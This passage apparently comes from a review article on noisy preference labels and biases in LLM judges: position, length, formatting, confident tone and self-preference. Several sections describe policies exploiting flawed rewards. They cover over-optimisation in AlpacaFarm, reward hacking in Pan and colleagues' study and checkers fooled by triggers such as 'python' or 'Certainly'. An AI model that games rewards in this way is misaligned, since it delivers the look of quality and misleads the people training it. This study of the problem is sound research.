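Random labels did not produce neutral scores. Chance patterns in the labels are unlikely to be the cause, because across 160,800 coin tosses the number of wins for the longer answer has a standard deviation of about 200, or roughly 0.1% of the pairs. The network itself is a more likely cause. Before training, its scores are an arbitrary function of the text, and length affects much of what it computes, so the scores may rise or fall with length by accident. If so, the direction of the correlation should vary between runs with different starting weights. A positive correlation in every run would suggest that something in the pretrained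 model favours long text.

Score differences were also very small when 50% of the labels were flipped. The share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to almost zero. If a developer trained a policy on these raw scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, such small differences might have little effect.

Some training methods rescale the scores, however. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, give the formula for one of the most common, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward counts relative to the group:

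$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are a hundred times smaller, $s$ is too, and $A_i$ hardly changes. A faint but consistent preference for length could then steer the policy about as strongly as a large one. This follows from the formula, but Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so his experiment doesn't show whether the answers would get longer. Longer answers after DPO training wouldn't show that the preference caused the growth, because the DPO loss can itself lengthen answers.

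### Reversing the closest pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. He reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins in an "easy swap" and the 30% with the smallest in a "hard swap". The hard swap nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while the easy swap left it largely intact. DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the hard swap, compared with 23% after the easy swap and 44% after half of all labels were swapped at random.

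Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones. However, Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas an unsure judge would get only some of them wrong, so the result is not strong support for the importance of near-ties. Suppose the labels on a set of close pairs favour the better answer 55% of the time. Replacing them with coin flips would reduce that to 50%, and a model could learn nothing from those pairs about which answer is better. Reversing them all reduces it to 45%, so the labels favour the worse answer more often than not. Coin flips would also change only about half of the labels in the group, or 15% of the dataset. The hard swap therefore tests a deliberate error in one direction and provides little evidence about random noise on near-ties.

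The result is also hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Reversing a 55% preference changes the expected share of labels by 10 percentage points, while reversing a 95% preference changes it by 90, so flipping the labels on easy pairs should have done more damage. The way the networks learn may explain the difference, but the experiment needs repeating with a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on a reward model, such as several human votes on each pair.

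The shifted labels in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment are closer to coin-flip noise on near-ties. When they shifted every label, each pair that people had graded 0, or about equal, randomly became a slight preference for one answer or the other. No clear preference changed direction, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed at the level reached with clean labels, as we would expect if random choices between equal answers cancel out. But the shift also changed the other grades, and the test is weak if few pairs started at 0.

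### From noisy labels to over-optimisation

The best evidence that random noise can cause harm comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator that replaces human annotators with language models. Its standard training labels came from 13 simulated annotators built on GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model. The researchers flipped each label with 25% probability, trained reward models on the results, and optimised LLaMA 7B against those reward models.

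At first, the optimised answers won more often against a reference model. Past a certain point, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Labels from people led to the same pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt that always returned its most probable verdict did not.

To find the cause of over-optimisation, the researchers varied the label noise and the number of annotators separately, using best-of-N selection. Without flips, the win rate kept improving as they chose from more candidates, whether the labels came from GPT-4 alone or from the whole pool. Adding flips produced most of the over-optimisation. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which it appeared, and it generally grew with the flip rate.

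Random errors cancel on average over a large amount of data, but the preference set in *AlpacaFarm* was built from only 10,000 instructions. With so few labels, the reward model learns some of the errors and repeats them whenever it scores a similar answer. Best-of-N selection picks answers with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake.

Choosing answers whose scores are too high by chance isn't enough to explain a falling win rate. If each score were the answer's quality plus independent, normally distributed error, choosing from more candidates would still improve quality, only more slowly. For quality to fall, the errors must be especially large among the highest-scoring answers or must favour something that makes answers worse. So random flips apparently left these reward models with mistakes that could be found by searching through more candidates. The experiment doesn't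 identify what the mistakes had in common, and there is no reason to assume it was length.

The lack of over-optimisation with GPT-4's labels doesn't show that those labels were unbiased. GPT-4 was also the evaluator in that comparison, so if it preferred a certain style, answers in that style would have counted as real improvements.

People also compared the trained policies with the reference model. The policy trained on the noisy pool won 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% for the model before preference training. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of the time, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. The gap between 43% and 50% can't be attributed to random flips alone, because the two policies also learned from different annotators.

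In a more recent study, Pan and colleagues flipped labels in a safety dataset and trained two reward models on it, one in the usual way and one with a method that discards suspicious labels. They then used each reward model to train policies with GRPO, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the policies' answers for safety. For a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, discarding suspicious labels raised the score from 0.727 to 0.745 on the HarmBench benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on the FFT benchmark.

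Pan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reward hacking. However, they report no results for a policy trained on the original labels, so it isn't clear how much harm the flips did. The scores could also be lower because the reward model learned less about safety.

### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

Another group of experiments uses no reward model. An automatic checker compares each answer with a known solution, or runs the program the policy has written, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect of random checking errors with the quantity

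$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both equal $\varepsilon$, then $J = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, the same factor as for randomly flipped preference labels. In theory, the policy learns more slowly as $J$ falls, learns nothing when $J$ is 0, and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

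Some policies improved despite a lot of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when trained on correct rewards. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower the final result when training time is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

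Random errors do less harm here than in *AlpacaFarm*, probably because they don't persist. If the checker makes a fresh random error each time it scores an answer, a bad answer that earns a reward once probably won't earn it the next time. But training a reward model on flipped labels can turn random errors into fixed ones. The model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same answer, so the policy can learn to repeat whatever earned the mistaken score.

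Some researchers went further and gave rewards unrelated to the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

The review describes three competing explanations for the gains. First, the training algorithm limits how far each update can change an answer's probability, and this limit may reinforce habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Second, the model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Third, the gains may depend on how strong the model was before training.

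*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the second explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the same Qwen model's performance, and reversed rewards quickly made it collapse. Random rewards left performance at its starting level or produced small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to the model learning the answer format. This suggests that memorised problems inflated the original result, although Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. Like Wu's length correlation, these results show that training on a signal with no information can still bring out tendencies the model already had.

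Errors that followed a feature of the answer had much larger effects than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy solved only 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", the policy stalled at 64.3%. But when a trigger like these worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because it offered too little extra reward. A judge's bias may likewise need to be fairly consistent before a policy learns to exploit it.

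## How judges choose between answers of equal quality

If a judge decided near-ties at random, a policy would have no bias to exploit. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether judges do this by giving them the same pairs of answers repeatedly. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o to the same task, and the 29 tasks ranged from coding to ethics. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. By these scores, the answers were close in quality, with an average gap of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

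Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. For each judge, eight of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20%, and the highest was 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.)

Despite the paper's title, most of these verdicts were much more consistent than coin flips. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would give a flip rate of about 44%, while the median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. On a typical pair, the judge returned the same verdict about 19 times out of 20, even though it had scored the two answers as almost equal in quality.

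The study doesn't show what decided those verdicts. GPT-4o-mini chose answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan attributes to a preference for the answer shown first. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote every answer A, and the order was supposed to vary between trials. The judge may have preferred its own answers, perhaps because they resembled text it would write.

The judges ran at their default randomness setting, and the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% at the lowest setting. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges disagreed on 7 of the 29 tasks. A developer who runs one judge with one prompt will therefore get fairly repeatable labels on close pairs, but another judge or prompt might produce different ones. The sample is small, and both judges came from OpenAI.

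### Position bias

Many judges favour answers in one position, either first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges by showing them pairs from MT-Bench in both orders. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less position bias than small, cheap ones.

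Smaller judges can be less consistent than a coin toss when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which covered 1,120 pairs judged in both orders, Llama 3 8B's two verdicts were inconsistent 76.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A coin toss would be inconsistent about half the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a benchmark of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 794 of these and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and chose the second position for 68 and the first for 38.

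Position bias also depends on how the two answers differ. A 2024 study by Shi and colleagues, cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that the bias was strongest when the quality gap was small. GPT-5.4-mini also changed its verdict far more often on the closest reading passages. However, in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges that received two identical plain answers declared a tie every time. Order affected their verdicts only when one answer had something that looked like a citation and the other didn't. So for some judges, position may matter only when the answers visibly differ.

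A small addition to the judge formula shows why position bias does little harm when the order is random:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s + \kappa\,o)$$

Here $o$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if A comes second, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the judge's bias toward the first position (negative if the bias is toward the second). As before, $a\,\Delta q$ is the effect of quality and $b\,\Delta s$ the effect of the surface feature. If the answers are equally good and the judge has no other bias, A wins with probability $\sigma(\kappa)$ in one order and $1-\sigma(\kappa)$ in the other, which averages to one half. Each label may be wrong, but the errors are unrelated to length, tone or anything else in the answers.

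A judge's preference for length favors the longer answer in either position. In the earlier example, 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log-odds. If the position bias $\kappa$ is 2, the longer answer wins 92% of ties when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, or about 55% overall. Without position bias it would win 62%. Position bias therefore adds noise and weakens the preference for length, but does not remove it.

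Some developers judge each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the verdicts agree. If the two verdicts are independent, the position terms cancel, and the odds that the agreed winner is the longer answer are $e^{b+\kappa} \times e^{b-\kappa} = e^{2b}$. In the example, the longer answer wins 73% of the ties that pass this filter. The filter removes position bias but strengthens the preference for length, for the same reason that a majority vote does.

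All this assumes the order is random. If a developer always puts the newer model's answer second, a judge that favours the second position will favour the newer model in every comparison.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a way to separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. The judge compares a candidate with a fixed reference answer in both orders, on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Half the difference between the two verdicts gives the preference for the candidate, and half their sum gives the preference for the position. On 500 candidates, a Nemotron judge mostly preferred whichever answer came first, while DeepSeek and Qwen judges slightly preferred the second and otherwise tracked quality. The preference for the candidate still combines quality with length, tone and formatting, because these stay with the answer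 when the order is swapped.

### Answers matched on a checkable criterion

Collecting more comparisons will not separate these influences. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Suppose each answer $i$ has an unknown quality $\theta_i$ and a known surface feature $x_i$, and the judge responds to $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, where $c$ is the strength of its bias. Now add $\delta x_i$ to every answer's quality and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. Each answer's sum is unchanged, so every predicted verdict is unchanged too. A judge that is biased towards long answers and a judge that correctly recognises long answers as better will therefore produce identical data. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. One solution is to show the judge two versions of the same content that differ only in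 the feature.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design. They took 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and simplified them so that each contained a question and three format rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it once in a more assertive tone, once in denser and wordier language, and once in a more flattering tone. A program checked that the answers still followed the rules.

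Four open models acted as judges. Their instructions were to decide only which answer followed the format rules better, ignoring length and order, and they could choose either answer or a tie. Since both answers followed every rule, a tie was always correct. The judges also gave each answer an absolute score from 1 to 7 for how well it followed the rules.

A second test used ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the same three styles, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the judges called a tie in the first test and how often the rewrite reversed the preference in the second.

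| Judge | Ties, pairwise | Ties, absolute | Reversals, pairwise | Reversals, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% | 32.3% | 8.9% |

In pairwise mode, the judges could declare a tie but almost never did, even though the two answers in every pair were equally good. They favoured the rewritten answers instead. The larger judges favoured the assertive version most, while the smaller ones often preferred the wordy version.

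The first test is the stronger of the two, because a program checked that the answers were equal on the criterion. In the MT-Bench test, assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites reversed 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of the pairwise verdicts on average. Three such different styles are unlikely to have almost exactly the same appeal. Part of the effect may come from rewriting itself, since o3-mini, which rewrote the answers, is a stronger writer than most of the models that produced the originals. The researchers also rewrote only losing answers, so any change to a close verdict could only count in favour of the rewrite. Testing neutral paraphrases of the losing answers would have shown how much of the 35% was due to style.

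The absolute scores look better partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives nearly every good answer a 7 will produce many ties whether or not the answers differ in quality. Ties were correct here because the answers were equally good, but they would be wrong if one answer were slightly better.

The study was also limited to open models released in 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because of their strong position bias and because the team couldn't access the probabilities behind the models' verdicts. The judges assessed answers only on format. When a judge has to assess overall quality, a clearer or more confident explanation may be better, so preferring it wouldn't necessarily be an error.

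### Length

Newer tests suggest that judges respond to apparent substance more than to the number of words. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built answers to factual questions from a bank of true and false statements. Every answer to a question had the same number of statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then padded half of the answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information, much like "there is no doubt that" in the answer about ice. Quality and elaboration therefore varied independently.

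The fifteen judges tested ranged from small open models to Claude Opus 4.8. Several cheap ones strongly preferred elaborated answers. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated bias of 1.78, so it would choose the elaborated answer about 86% of the time between two answers of equal quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an estimated bias of 1.32 and would choose it about 79% of the time. Phi-4 was nearly neutral, and the frontier judges showed no such bias.

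For the cheap judges, the bias also affected choices between answers of unequal quality. Each set of 30 answers included five in which every statement was true. Ranking the answers by Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts put only half of those five in the top five on average, and more comparisons did not improve the result. When the researchers removed the part of each answer's score that was associated with elaboration, the share rose to 82%. Evidently, the judge had ranked some answers with false statements above fully true ones because of their elaboration.

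The same paper reports separate checks in which GPT-4o-mini judged answers of equal content. The model chose the more elaborate answer every time, but it penalised obvious filler.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found something similar with an earlier GPT-4 as the judge. They split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability, which doesn't depend on length, covers things like correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measured by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

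Hu and colleagues concluded that length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers hold more information. Copying an answer out three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below the original's. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. When the researchers asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

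If this is right, much of what looks like length bias is a reasonable preference for fuller answers. That preference probably explains many verdicts on ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer does say more. But entropy measures unpredictability, not usefulness. Repeating a sentence doesn't raise it, but adding an empty clause in new words does, so the measure can't distinguish information from text that merely looks informative. Xu, Zeng and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of statements, and several judges still preferred the elaborated version. A policy trained on such labels would earn little reward by repeating itself but could earn more by sounding thorough.

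Frontier judges may have a length bias on some tasks. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A tie counted as the correct verdict. The bias score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The last column gives the same kind of score for formatting.

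| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts across 50 pairs, so it shows little more than that the model has no strong preference for length. All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, they chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

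The high score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to interpret because expanding an answer to nearly three times its length may well add useful explanation, in which case a tie isn't the right verdict. Some evidence suggests that a model can make an answer wordier without changing its quality. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people compared each of 250 original answers with a verbose version. Their average ratings were within 0.06 of the midpoint of a five-point scale, which meant equal quality. But those were different edits, and Soumik did not report a similar check on the length pairs.

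Developers who label large datasets often choose cheaper judges, such as gpt-oss-120b for LLM-jp-4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for CantoneseLLM. These two studies tested neither model, so how length affects either model's choice between matched answers remains unknown.

### Confident tone when one answer is worse

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone could make up for a real fault. For each prompt, they compared an answer that followed all three format rules with another that broke one, two or all three. They then made only the faulty answer more assertive. The judges were the two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

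Before the change in tone, both judges usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. Afterwards, their pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the worse answer broke one or two rules, and less when it broke all three. Their absolute scores were about as accurate as before. The confident tone therefore affected more than ties, since it could outweigh broken rules that a program can detect, even though the prompt told the judges to consider only those rules.

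The bias might also grow stronger as the quality gap closes, which is one way near-ties could matter for training. This experiment can't show whether it does, because a bias of constant strength would also change more verdicts on closer pairs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues had data that could help answer this, because quality and elaboration varied independently, but their model uses the same bias value for every quality gap.

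In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a large model to discover features that mislead a judge, such as novelty or an exact match with the source text, and to add them to incorrect answers. The test questions had objectively correct answers. The edits raised the average error rate of seven small open judges by 6.9 percentage points. The increase was largest in mathematics (11.1 points), where the judges had made the fewest errors before the edits, and smaller in coding (6.8 points) and reasoning (5.5 points), where their error rates had been closer to chance. This pattern does not fit neatly with the idea that biases matter most when a judge is unsure.

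Under the judge formula, an unsure judge should be at least as easy to mislead as a fairly confident one. One explanation is that a judge can score close to 50% without being unsure. If it is confidently right on half of the pairs and confidently wrong on the rest, a surface feature won't change many verdicts. So a pair that is hard for the judge isn't always one it rates as nearly tied.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the method found 48 misleading features for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 for the 7-billion model and 19 for the 14-billion model. But errors rose more on average for the 14-billion model (10.1 points) than for the smallest one (4.5 points), which had already been guessing on many questions. Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from edited answers, and four of the five stronger models they tested on it did no better than chance. Because they had selected those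 answers to be difficult, the result is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary labelling.

Tone can also change how models rank. Tripathi and colleagues used another model to make the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. When Llama 3.3 70B compared answers in pairs, those three models rose sharply in the ranking. The ranking changed less when the researchers calculated it from absolute scores.

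### Formatting

In Soumik's study, formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. Each pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the five judges clearly preferred the markdown version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means that markdown's share of the verdicts was 76 percentage points higher than plain prose's. Soumik also swapped the positions of the two versions, so position bias doesn't explain the preference. When the two answers in a pair were identical, no judge's preference for a position exceeded 0.04. In the check by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the markdown answer in every pair with equal content.

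Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. Two people who compared 30 of Soumik's pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more, but the most biased judges would still favor markdown more than people do.

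Formatting may be the clearest current example of a preference that judges share when two answers are nearly equal in quality. This preference appears in judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and it is strong even in models that don't favour longer answers. A policy can also easily add more formatting.

### How often the judge's choice is right

A preference that decides exact ties may matter less if the judge still recognises small differences in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) offers evidence that it does. GPT-5 scored answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs.

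On 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score, but a reference score, which Landesberg calls the oracle, was higher for one of them. The ties arose largely because GPT-5 used the scale coarsely. When it compared these answers directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it agreed with the oracle 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose with the gap between the oracle scores, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones.

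The reliability of these figures depends on the oracle, which was a score between 0 and 1 that came with each answer in an existing dataset, not a new set of human votes. Landesberg took the scores as given. If whatever produced them also favoured long or well-formatted answers, agreement with the oracle would partly reflect a shared bias.

These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. A judge forced to choose can reveal a real difference that its scores hide, but it will also choose when there is no difference. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell which has happened. Even assuming a perfect oracle, about a third of the verdicts on small gaps were wrong. Landesberg doesn't report whether those errors were random or favoured longer or more polished answers. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared systems that hold spoken conversations in *MTalk-Bench*, and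 also found that judges agreed well with people when two systems were far apart and much less when the systems were close.

Pairwise judging isn't always better. Landesberg also had the judge choose the best of four answers under a fixed budget. Comparing all the answers in pairs gave worse results than scoring them separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

Absolute scores can be noisy. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If two answers differed by 0.36 points on average, a single score for each would put the one with the higher average ahead only about two thirds of the time. On close pairs, labels based on single scores would contain much more random noise than pairwise verdicts do. This noise makes the labels less informative but is less likely to teach the policy a surface feature. *Am I More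 Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also reports that judges with a scoring rubric favour options in certain positions on the list. Both answers are usually scored with the same list, so this bias should largely cancel when a developer compares their scores.

Stronger judges also have fewer near-ties. Landesberg had five judges score answers to 500 prompts and measured how well the scores tracked the oracle among answers to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger judge can probably separate many pairs by quality that the weaker one can't.

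### Whether people have the same preferences

Human labels aren't neutral either. In *MTalk-Bench*, people and three AI judges compared pairs of spoken answers. People chose the longer answer 56.5% of the time, 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. Among the AI judges, the difference was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The figures from Du and colleagues don't support their claim that the judges' length bias is substantially greater than the human one. The 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the longer answer is 53.6% to 59.3%, which overlaps with the interval of 56.7% to 60.6% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, the most biased judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers less than people did. The researchers also didn't match the answers on quality, so part of every evaluator's preference for longer answers may have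 been justified.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of written answers, came closer to separating length from content. It analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, labelled by 102 researchers, and used a regression to account for each answer's citations and unique content, meaning content missing from the other answer. After this adjustment, the researchers showed no significant preference for length. Two of the four AI judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, still strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained specifically to compare answers, had almost no such preference. All four judges also gave more weight to unique content than the researchers did, which fits the idea that judges favour answers that appear more informative.

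The regression measures content by how similar the two texts are, so it can't fully account for quality. Even so, expert readers behaved differently from some of the judges on the same pairs. Annotators also behaved differently from judges in most of the comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues.

How much of a judge's preference counts as bias depends on what the label is for. If developers want to predict which answer people will choose, the label should reflect preferences that people share, such as a preference for longer answers, and the judge is wrong only to the extent that its preference is stronger than theirs. If developers want to identify the more accurate or useful answer, copying the human preference for length is also an error, and comparing the judge's choices with human votes won't reveal it.

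## Whether judges prefer text that resembles their own

A judge that favours markdown or an assured tone may simply be favouring its own way of writing. Researchers usually call this self-preference, but the term covers four different effects:

- A judge may favour answers that it wrote.
- It may favour answers by a related model, such as a larger or smaller version of itself.
- It may favour text that it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it.
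- It may change its score when the prompt names the author.

In preference training, the policy often writes both answers in a pair. When it does, authorship can't decide the label, but one answer can still be easier for the judge to predict.

Researchers measure predictability by perplexity. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, perplexity is

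$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it generated them by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability. This makes it hard to tell whether a judge prefers its own answers because it wrote them or because the text is familiar.

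### Better answers and biased judges

If a strong model compares its answers with a weaker model's and picks its own 90% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better 90% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate the two with "gold judgments", which are verdicts from models unrelated to either writer. They assume that judge A picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b_A)$, where $\delta$ is the quality gap and $b_A$ is the judge's bias towards itself. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

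$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big],$$

averaged over prompts. In practice, it is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judgments give them.

The gold judgments came from a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were tested as judges on 500 prompts from each of three datasets covering general instructions, translation and truthfulness. In a check on 100 pairs, the gold judgments matched human judgments 74% of the time.

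Without the correction, Qwen2.5-72B would look slightly biased toward its own answers, because it gave them a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points.

Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, a judge can get a high DBG score by guessing. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers about 50% of the time and score about 42 points.

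Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for guessing. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the opponent's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that opponent. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own losing answer than it gave the replacement. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using the answers and gold judgments that Chen and colleagues released.

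| Judge size (parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose losing answers about half the time, whether they were its own or another model's. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were specific to their own answers. This reverses the earlier conclusion about size.

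A larger judge's losing answers might also be closer to winning than the substitutes were. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes from models of similar accuracy, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

They repeated the test on four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, but the results varied widely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points more than other models' wrong answers, although it had only 50 wrong answers to test. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models'.

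### Criteria that a program can check

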